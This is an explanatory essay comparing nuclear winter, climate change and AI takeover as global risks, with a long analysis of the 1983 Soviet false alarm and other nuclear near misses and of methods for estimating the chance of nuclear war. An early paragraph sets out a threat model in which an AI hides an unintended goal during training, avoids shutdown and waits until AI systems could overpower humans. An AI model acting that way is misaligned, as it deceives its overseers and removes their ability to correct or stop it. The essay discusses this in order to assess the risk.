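# Near misses, disasters short of extinction, and the long-run future: nuclear winter, climate change and AI takeover compared

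## The three dangers and the terms used to compare them

Nuclear winter, climate change and AI takeover are three ways in which human activity could damage civilisation across the planet. Researchers on global catastrophe often list them together. For example, a RAND assessment by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covers artificial intelligence, nuclear war and rapid climate change alongside pandemics, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ranking such dangers means asking how likely each catastrophe is, which people often try to judge from near misses such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983. It also means asking how much of the harm would last, and in particular whether a disaster that people survive, such as a world war or a pandemic, changes what we can expect of the distant future.

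Nuclear winter is the global cooling and crop failure that would follow if a nuclear war set cities on fire and their soot blocked out sunlight. The war might be over in hours or days, but the soot would take years to clear. Climate studies that Shulman and Thornley cite in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* suggest that temperature and rainfall would drop low enough to kill most crops, though other researchers doubt that the effects would be so severe. Famine would then reach countries that had taken no part in the fighting. The cause would be a decision or mistake by a few people in nuclear-armed states. For nuclear winter to follow, a war must start, many cities must burn, and the soot must rise high enough to stay up. An incident that almost starts a war stops short of the first of these steps.

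Climate change is the warming caused by greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas. It builds up over decades and does its damage over centuries, through heat, failed harvests, rising seas and displacement. Billions of people contribute to it, as do firms and governments, and no single order could start or stop it. A climate catastrophe would also have no obvious starting point. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* makes the general point that existential outcomes may result from many interacting social and natural processes, a good number of which would seem too minor on their own to count as global risks. An example would be warming that worsened a food shortage, which then worsened a war.

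AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It has never happened, so the case for worrying about it rests on an argument about how it could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the reward often fails to capture what the developers want. Shulman and Thornley mention a system that paused Tetris forever so as not to lose. They argue that a far more capable system with an unintended goal could learn that being shut down would prevent it from achieving that goal. It would then have reason to perform well in training and hide the goal until AI systems together could defeat any human response. Companies and governments that cut corners in a race to build such systems would share the blame. The harm is the loss of control, with or without mass death, and it could happen suddenly or through a long series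 of small concessions.

Lasting harm is part of the meaning of "AI takeover", because a takeover that humans soon reversed would not count as one. Whether nuclear winter or climate change would cause lasting harm is an open question. The soot that causes a nuclear winter, for example, eventually falls out of the sky, whatever state it leaves people in. Any comparison of the three has to allow for this difference.

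### Existential catastrophe and sub-existential disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He divides such catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with no way out.

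This is a high bar. Ord says "new dark ages" would not meet it, and Shulman and Thornley explain that an event is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. Nuclear war and climate change could still qualify without killing everyone. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives as examples a nuclear war whose survivors stay at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology, and warming that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. She adds that if AI systems replaced humanity and then created large numbers of other beings with good lives, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, since what matters on her account is the value of the future rather than the survival of one species.

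A sub-existential disaster is a vast disaster that does not itself cause extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent loss of control. Bostrom called such events "endurable", and his examples in *Existential Risks* were a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this scheme puts genocide in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk can still be serious and unacceptable, so the objection applies mainly to readers who treat the categories as a scale of moral seriousness. Many authors use "global catastrophic risk" for roughly the same events, but they define it differently. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, admit that the term has no sharp definition. Shulman and Thornley set their threshold for a global catastrophe at five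 billion deaths.

"Sub-existential" describes only the immediate damage. A war that killed half of humanity would be sub-existential on the day it ended, but whether it had also destroyed humanity's future would depend on what the survivors did over the following centuries. Nick Beckstead, who worked on these risks at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, chose more neutral terms in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). A "level 1 event" is a continuous chain of events involving the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, and a "level 2 event" is one involving human extinction. He avoided the usual labels because applying them depends on long-term consequences that are very hard to predict. He wanted to ask whether a level 1 event is an existential risk, and his terms let him do so without seeming to contradict himself.

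The levels have their own weakness because they are based on death counts. AI systems that took permanent control without killing anyone would reach neither level. Beckstead grants that some events do not fit neatly, and calls the deliberate misuse of advanced AI a level 1 event "or perhaps a negative trajectory change". A trajectory change is a lasting difference in how good the long-run future is, whether or not humanity survives. A disaster may also be an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of a later existential catastrophe without being one itself.

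A sharper definition would not remove the uncertainty, as Greaves shows. Suppose that an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it in fact brings about the loss of most of the future's value. Then nobody living through it could be sure of its status, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may yet fall. She therefore leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. An event C qualifies if

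E(V) − E(V if C) > α × (E(V) − E(V if X))

where V is value, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%. The "if" concerns what C would bring about. The discovery that a dictatorship is secretly unbreakable would be terrible news, but the catastrophe happened earlier, when the dictatorship took over.

Suppose a war leaves a one-in-ten chance that civilisation never recovers. If failure to recover means losing nearly everything, the war cuts the expected value of the future by about 10%. That is far short of either threshold, so the war is sub-existential by forecast. If civilisation then never recovers, the war was an existential catastrophe by result.

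### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate class of disaster. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war or between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he chose the second.

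If only deaths count, Parfit's answer is wrong. With a world population of eight billion, the first step, from peace to a war that kills 99% of people, kills 7.92 billion. The last step, from that war to extinction, kills a further 80 million. His answer depends on the people who would otherwise have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. If extinction forfeits those lives and the 99% war does not, the last step loses more than a million times as many lives as the first.

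The second part of that condition is that the survivors recover. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* supposes that the remaining 1% can eventually rebuild civilisation to some equivalent level. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog goes further and predicts that civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". Recovery can mean the return of population, technology or institutions. Parfit's conclusion requires enough of all three to make the later future about as good as it would have been without the war, so a return to eight billion people under a permanent tyranny would not be enough.

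Let F be the number of future lives at stake and s the chance that the survivors recover fully, and treat a failure to recover as the loss of all of F. The 99% war then kills 7.92 billion people at once and causes an average loss of (1 − s) × F future lives. Killing the last 1% adds 80 million immediate deaths and the loss of the remaining s × F. When F is 10¹⁶, the immediate deaths barely affect the result, and the last step is the larger loss as long as s is above one half. At s = 0.9 it is about nine times as large, consistent with Parfit's claim that the last step is worse. But the 99% war still carries an expected loss of 10¹⁵ future lives, more than a hundred thousand times the number it kills outright, so a disaster with survivors can also do most of its expected harm in the distant future.

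The size of F is also open to dispute. *High risk, low reward* sets out a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, so the whole future is worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If a century holds ten billion lives, the last step then outweighs the first by about five to one even when recovery is certain, which is far less than a million to one. Anyone who gives no weight to people who would never exist can drop F, which makes the first step the larger one. Greaves lists this dispute in population ethics among the reasons why the badness of extinction is controversial.

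Schubert and colleagues asked members of the public to make a version of Parfit's comparison, with 80% in place of 99%. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% judged the last step, from 80% dead to extinction, to be the larger one. Parfit had guessed correctly that most people would judge the first step larger. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers used a short text to ask participants to consider the long-term consequences and tell them that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. It reached 77% when the text described that future as extraordinarily good. The 50% result is harder to interpret because the text both drew attention to the future and raised the possibility of recovery, and either could have changed the answers.

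### Likelihood and lasting harm

Expected value combines the two questions without confusing them. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) explains that one calculates it by multiplying the likelihood of each possible outcome by its value and adding up the products. By this measure, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth more than saving one life for certain. The table applies the method to two imaginary dangers, using invented numbers.

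| | Danger A | Danger B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens this century | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 4 billion | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 400 million | 80 million |
| Chance, if it happens, that the long-run future is lost | 1% | 50% |
| Expected loss of the long-run future | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Danger A is ten times as likely as danger B and has five times the expected deaths, but danger B has five times the expected lasting loss. A government concerned with its living citizens could therefore rank A as worse, and a philosopher concerned with the next million years could rank B as worse, even if both accept every number in the table.

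Real estimates for a single danger can differ just as widely. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. If only a full-scale nuclear war could cause such a catastrophe, his estimates imply that roughly one such war in fifty would ruin the future for good.

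Near misses are evidence about the top row of the table. A long record of false alarms might persuade someone that nuclear war is more likely than it seemed, but it shouldn't change their estimate of the chance that survivors rebuild. Evidence about recovery comes chiefly from past disasters and from what people know about the causes of progress, and Beckstead points out in a post for GiveWell that there is essentially no precedent for a catastrophe on the scale of level 1. This lack of precedent matters because the ranking is very sensitive to the chance of recovery. If the chance that danger A destroys the long-run future is 5% instead of 1%, the two dangers tie on expected lasting loss. Above 5%, danger A has the larger expected lasting loss as well as the larger expected death toll.

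## The 1983 Soviet false alarm and what counts as a near miss

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm in a bunker south of Moscow signalled that the United States had fired a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. Within minutes the count rose to five, but no missiles had been fired. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and admirers later called him the man who saved the world. Contributors to the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, write that his decision "likely avoided" a large-scale nuclear war.

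If only one man's judgment prevented a catastrophe in 1983, nuclear war may be much more likely than the decades of peace suggest. The false alarm is much weaker evidence of this if other safeguards would have prevented a catastrophe without him.

### The night of 26 September

The alarm came from Oko (Russian for "eye"), a new system of early-warning satellites. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes of warning. Satellites that detected the launch itself might extend this to 30 minutes, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000). The Soviet military put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Petrov knew the system well because he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).

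Relations between the superpowers were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet intelligence had been searching since 1981 for signs of an American surprise attack, according to a case study of the alarm by Chatham House, a London international affairs institute. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet pilot had shot down a Korean airliner that his commanders took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board.

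Forden and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields almost edge-on. Its designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the infrared sensors. That night, however, the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, as they can near the autumn equinox. High clouds, with little air above them to absorb the light, could then have reflected sunlight into the sensors, producing a glare like a missile's exhaust. Further launches appeared as sunlight reflected off more clouds.

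Petrov's console gave the warning the highest reliability grade. Pavel Podvig (2025), a nuclear-forces specialist, reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software but could not see a launch in the satellite picture. Petrov also doubted the warning because he thought the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not five missiles from a single base, and that a surprise attack was unlikely even at such a tense time. No radar had confirmed the launches, and he knew that Oko was new and that false alarms happened. Even the top reliability grade made him suspicious, because the system should not have been capable of such certainty in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

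His centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army. That post reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff, and the General Staff could alert the country's leaders. Petrov told the army command post that he judged the alarm to be false, then had to wait to find out whether he was right.

A high-level commission investigated the false alarm and reported to the minister of defence. It reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat, and he said in 2004 that giving him a medal would have meant blaming the eminent scientists who had built the system. From 1984, the Soviet Union apparently kept another satellite in a different orbit to watch the American missile fields from a second angle.

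### Did Petrov avert a nuclear war?

The standard account assumes that the alarm stopped with Petrov and that Soviet leaders would have fired if it had reached them. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, for example, Kimball (2019) writes that Petrov later described refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives a similar version and credits him with perhaps preventing an all-out nuclear war.

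Podvig disputes both assumptions. He thinks the system had probably sent the first alarm automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, and that Petrov's assessment followed. He and his co-authors had raised this possibility in 2000, because Petrov's recollections suggested that the General Staff was already calling him for more information. Chatham House reports a common view that senior officials did not discuss the details at the time, though it adds that accounts differ. If Podvig is right, Petrov could give Moscow his assessment of the alarm but could not have kept the alarm from reaching it.

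The second assumption is that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect an attack and before any warhead lands. Podvig writes that Soviet planners considered this policy in the late 1960s and rejected it. They had no radars far enough forward to give the leadership time to decide. They were also confident that many of their missiles would survive an attack, since American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy them all in their silos. The planners chose to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever was left.

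In peacetime, Soviet launch systems were physically incapable of carrying out an order to fire. If a serious alarm reached the General Staff, the duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed to act, they would send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could choose not to respond, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident. If the leaders were dead, a backup command post could act, but it too needed evidence of explosions.

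In the early 1980s the Soviet military began preparing to fire back during an attack rather than after it had ended. Both the new plan and the old one required detonations before the Soviets fired back, so five phantom missiles could have led at most to a preliminary command.

Podvig also thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov's help. The best evidence comes from earlier mistakes. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 calibration data that traced the path of an American missile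 were mistaken for a real launch at another site. Neither alarm started the retaliation procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and the staff at all but one of them recognised the mistake.

So false alarms could reach the top without provoking a response. But none of these alarms came at a time as tense as the autumn of 1983, and no officer in Petrov's position had vouched for the attack in any of them. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig called it certain that someone would have spotted the error at some stage, but in 2025 he called it only likely. He also admitted in the 2022 post that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

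His claim about waiting for detonations is more important, because it would hold even if every officer in the chain had been fooled. Chatham House also believes that the Soviet Union had no policy of launching on warning, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the alarm could "very easily" have resulted in nuclear retaliation. Elsewhere, the same study says that Petrov's report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which is also the worst result that Podvig considers possible.

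Podvig acknowledges that the evidence for all this is thin. Hardly any documents on Soviet incidents are available, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is fairly confident that researchers know about the most serious incidents, but we cannot tell from a written procedure how frightened leaders would have behaved. He also lists conditions that made accidents more dangerous. Small failures in complex systems can combine in unforeseen ways. Secrecy kept people in one part of the nuclear forces from knowing what had gone wrong in another, and mistrust made each side more likely to misread the other. The same false alarm would have been more dangerous during a crisis.

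A similar false alarm could also be more dangerous today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that launch on warning has become Russia's preferred option, but he writes that false alarms would definitely become more dangerous if it did.

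### Outcomes, barriers and luck

A near miss is an event that could have led to a stated catastrophe by an identifiable chain of steps but was stopped before the end. How near the 1983 alarm came depends heavily on which outcome is stated. Soviet leaders could plausibly have reacted by sending a preliminary command. A Soviet launch was much less likely, because it depended on explosions that were not going to happen. Nuclear winter was even less likely, because it would have taken more than the start of a war. Someone who calls the incident "a near miss" without naming the outcome may therefore count it as strong evidence about nuclear winter, when it mainly shows how easily a warning system could produce a convincing false alarm.

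How close an outcome was also depends on what could still have prevented it. The table lists the barriers between the satellite's error and a Soviet launch, according to Podvig's reconstruction.

| Barrier | What it relied on | Could the satellite's error defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov and his crew | The picture from the satellite, and their sense of how a war would start | Possibly, if they trusted the computer |
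| Early-warning army and Air Defence Forces | The alarm, Petrov's assessment and separate radar data | Less easily, because the radars would have seen nothing |
| General Staff and political leaders | Reports from below and their view of American intentions | Possibly, if the officers below them had confirmed the attack |
| Waiting for detonations | Explosions on Soviet territory | No |

The number of barriers can mislead when several of them depend on the same information. Suppose that three barriers, A, B and C, each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. But a general may be more inclined to believe an alarm that a colonel has already confirmed. The correct calculation is

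P(all fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

If each failure raises the chance of the next to one half, the chance that all three barriers fail is 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in forty. In this invented example, the barriers are 25 times as likely to all fail as they would be if their failures were independent.

Dependence can also improve safety. Podvig thinks the poor reputation of the Soviet warning systems helped prevent disaster, because operators throughout the chain tended to blame strange signals on malfunctions. A more reliable system might have earned more trust, which would have made its rare errors more dangerous.

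Some barriers to nuclear war are there by design, while others depend on who happens to be on duty. Soviet planners built in the wait for detonations, but Petrov was on duty that night only because he was covering for a sick colleague, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. His scepticism was not simply an accident, however. Forden and colleagues explain that his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, so judging one to be false was part of his work, even if he stretched some rules in doing it. One can test how much luck mattered by imagining an officer who knew less about the software and trusted the computer more. On Podvig's account, that officer might have caused a far more frightening night, but still not a nuclear war.

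### A submarine, a training tape and a research rocket

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships pursued and harassed the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, is often said to have nearly ordered the crew to fire it before Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine detachment, talked him out of it. The historian Sergey Radchenko warns in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that this story comes from contradictory oral testimony, with some versions having Savitsky nearly give the order twice. Radchenko endorses another historian's judgment that the chance of Savitsky's actions starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, even counts submarine captains among the people who stopped the crisis from escalating.

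Arkhipov's part is therefore uncertain, but it is clearer that there were few barriers to firing the torpedo. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union handed nuclear torpedoes over to the crew once the weapons were aboard ship, and that devices to block unauthorised use came much later. If Savitsky had decided to fire, only the people around him could have stopped him. That makes B-59 a possible near miss for a nuclear explosion at sea, though the main doubt is whether he ever came close to giving the order. The case for a near miss with full-scale nuclear war is weaker, because President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would still have had to decide how to respond, and Khrushchev regarded nuclear war as suicidal.

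The American alarm of 9 November 1979 began when a recording of a simulated Soviet attack somehow entered the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and officers took it for a real attack. According to Kimball, American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the plane that serves as an emergency command post took off. Westberg (2016) reports in *Close calls*, a short piece for a peace research foundation, that the mistake became obvious after six minutes.

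The 1979 alarm went further than Petrov's in one respect. American forces prepared to fight, whereas Podvig finds no evidence that the Soviet General Staff considered acting in 1983. The United States also lacked the strongest Soviet safeguard against a mistaken launch, since its procedures allowed the president to launch before any warhead had landed. The remaining safeguards were the chance to discover the error and the president's own judgment. The 1979 alarm therefore has a better claim than the 1983 one to be a near miss for a mistaken nuclear launch, although nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone asked President Carter to order a launch.

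An alarm on 3 June 1980 may have come closer to starting a nuclear war. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said that his military assistant woke him with news of 2,200 Soviet missiles. He was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false. Carter would still have had to agree. Published accounts disagree about the cause. Kimball blames simulation software, but *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists a faulty computer chip for June 1980 and an exercise tape for November 1979. Kimball may have merged the two stories.

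The Norwegian rocket launch of 25 January 1995 shows how a dramatic claim can go beyond the evidence. Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and on radar it resembled an American Trident missile. Norway had notified Russia in December, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. The early-warning station at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far north, detected the rocket and very likely raised an alarm.

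The next day President Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No well-informed and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. The news agency Interfax initially reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

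Even if Yeltsin told the truth, standard procedure would have had him send at most a preliminary command, and there is no account of him sending one. Relations with the United States were also good, which made a surprise attack hard to believe. A false alarm is a near miss only if someone could plausibly have acted on it. By that test, it is doubtful that the 1995 incident came close to producing even a preliminary command, and it is a very weak example of a near miss for nuclear war.

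### Luck or prudence

Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani list thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in their Chatham House report and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that fear of retaliation is not the only plausible reason nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often in breach of protocol. Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews alleged crises and technical incidents from the same decades and rejects this conclusion. He argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful and responsible, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

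Both sides credit careful people, but they disagree about whether the world can count on such people being in the right place. The evidence from Soviet command centres somewhat favours Tertrais. The staff of about thirty centres received a mistaken alert order and all but one group ignored it, so the result did not depend on one exceptional officer.

The NATO exercise Able Archer, held in November 1983, is better evidence for luck. It rehearsed the launch of nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders responded by raising the readiness of some of their nuclear forces. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level. Chatham House reports that he acted on instinct and that standard procedure required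 him to take the matter to his superiors. He later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given had he known what he learned afterwards. His restraint looks prudent, but it depended partly on not knowing how large the Soviet alert was.

Podvig's work on Soviet procedures cannot settle the wider dispute, since only four of the thirteen incidents began with an error by a warning system or its operators, and two of those were American. Five incidents involved a conflict that was already escalating, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. A rule against launching on warning offers little protection when leaders are considering using nuclear weapons on purpose. Bennett also points out that secrecy leaves any list of close calls biased and incomplete, and that the true number is presumably higher.

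Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how close a crisis came to war with whether the people responsible could reliably have stopped it from going further. Pelopidas, in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. Closeness is a separate matter because it depends on how much more had to go wrong. An incident can stay far from war even though control has failed, because nothing else happens to go wrong.

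The two can also differ when leaders deliberately raise the risk of war. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work Katzenstein discusses, described a nuclear threat that "leaves something to chance". A government makes such a threat credible by letting a situation develop that neither side can fully control. Its leaders may not intend to start a war, and they may have full command of their own forces at the outset, but they knowingly accept a risk that they cannot manage.

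Tertrais could therefore be right that every incident was far from nuclear war without having shown that good control was the reason. Poor control also does not show that war was close. In 1995 control failed because Norway's warning never reached the people who needed it, yet Russia was probably not close to launching a missile. On B-59, Moscow had no device that could have stopped Savitsky from firing, but the chance that he would fire may have been tiny.

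## Estimating the chance of nuclear war from near misses

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to count past cases. Nuclear war has happened only once, when the United States attacked Japan in 1945, which by 2018 gave a rate of one war in 72 years. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, explain why this rate is a poor guide. The United States invented the bomb during that war, which cannot happen again. No other country had the bomb then, so the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The danger also changes with relations between states, and the count leaves out near misses.

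Near misses supply some of the missing data. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres had failed at between ten and a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank. Analysts could have used these earlier failures to warn of the danger before the crash, when a count of fatal accidents alone would have made Concorde look perfectly safe.

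### The formula

To apply this method to war, an analyst breaks the path to war into steps and multiplies:

λ(war) = λ(start) × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here λ(start) is the number of initiating events per year, such as false alarms or confrontations. Each P is the chance of the next step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two serious alarms occur each year, one in 50 reaches the president, and the president launches in response to one in 100 of those. The rate of war is then 2 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.0004 per year, or one war every 2,500 years on average.

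If the yearly rate of nuclear war, λ, stays constant, the probability of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). At 1% a year, this is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Nobody thinks the rate is really constant. Hellman suspects that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next such month will come.

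A near miss adds to the count of events that could have started a nuclear war, which raises the estimated chance of one. But it is also another case in which such an event did not escalate to war, which lowers the estimated chance that such events do.

### Hellman's estimate for a crisis like that of 1962

In 2008, Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explained the calculation in a class handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012). To keep the problem manageable, he considered only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba.

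| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three events between 1960 and 2010 |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Hellman's judgment |

The first two rows give a 2% chance of a crisis each year. Including the third row gives a 0.2% to 1% annual chance of nuclear use, and including the fourth gives a 0.02% to 0.5% annual chance of full-scale war. Over a 78-year life, the chance of full-scale war comes to between 1.5% and about 32%.

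Hellman's three initiating events were the American missiles sent to Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The last two are debatable, but including them doesn't affect the result, because three events in 50 years, with one in three becoming a crisis, works out to one crisis in 50 years. If Hellman had found ten events, the first row would have risen to 20% a year and the second would have fallen to one in ten. He has since merged the two rows into a single estimate of how often major crises occur.

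His figure therefore depends on one crisis and two judgments. A single event in 50 years is weak evidence of the underlying rate, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one crisis in 2,000 years to one in nine years. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that Hellman should have used ranges for his first two inputs too, because a slightly different history would have given different counts. Carrying both ends of the confidence interval through his other two steps widens the range for full-scale war from 0.02–0.5% a year to about 0.0005–2.8%.

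Hellman based the third step on the recollections of people who were there. President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounts Bundy's and Dillon's views because neither man knew that Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. This is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it does not show that Kennedy's was right, because Kennedy did not know these things either. Kennedy may also have meant any war with the Soviet Union, including a conventional one.

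In a summary of the 2008 analysis, Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. That would be correct if his inputs were sound, but leaving out other routes cannot make up for a conditional probability that is ten times too high.

Hellman later adopted a simpler argument in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020). He asks which power of ten best fits the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war from any cause. 10% is almost certainly too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would then be less than one in 500. 0.1% seems too low to him, because it would mean that present policies could continue for about a thousand years before such a war. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

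Arithmetic is enough to reject a risk of 10% a year, but Hellman's case against 0.1% depends on a judgment about how dangerous crises are. He expects about 15 crises like that of 1962 in a thousand years, and thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. If each has a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one does is 79%. With Bundy's estimate of 1% per crisis, it is only 14%, and 0.1% a year is no longer too low. Even at 10% per crisis, one such crisis every 66 years gives a risk of only 0.15% a year. To reach 1% a year, Hellman must assume either that each crisis is much more dangerous or that lesser crises and false alarms add a lot to the risk.

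### A fault tree for false alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines inadvertent war, which it defines as war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes to be a counterattack. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. The analyst adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplies when several conditions must all hold.

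The steps come from American procedure. A signal from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, in which operators check it. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. During a crisis, a signal from only one type of sensor may be enough to bring in the president if nobody can explain it in time.

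Barrett and colleagues had real data for the lower steps. Between 1977 and 1983, American operators held between 43 and 255 display conferences a year. They held two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues adapted Hellman's numbers for the chance of a crisis, with 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum, and assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. The time to decide ranged from effectively zero, for a missile fired by a submarine near the coast, to about 25 minutes, for one fired from another continent.

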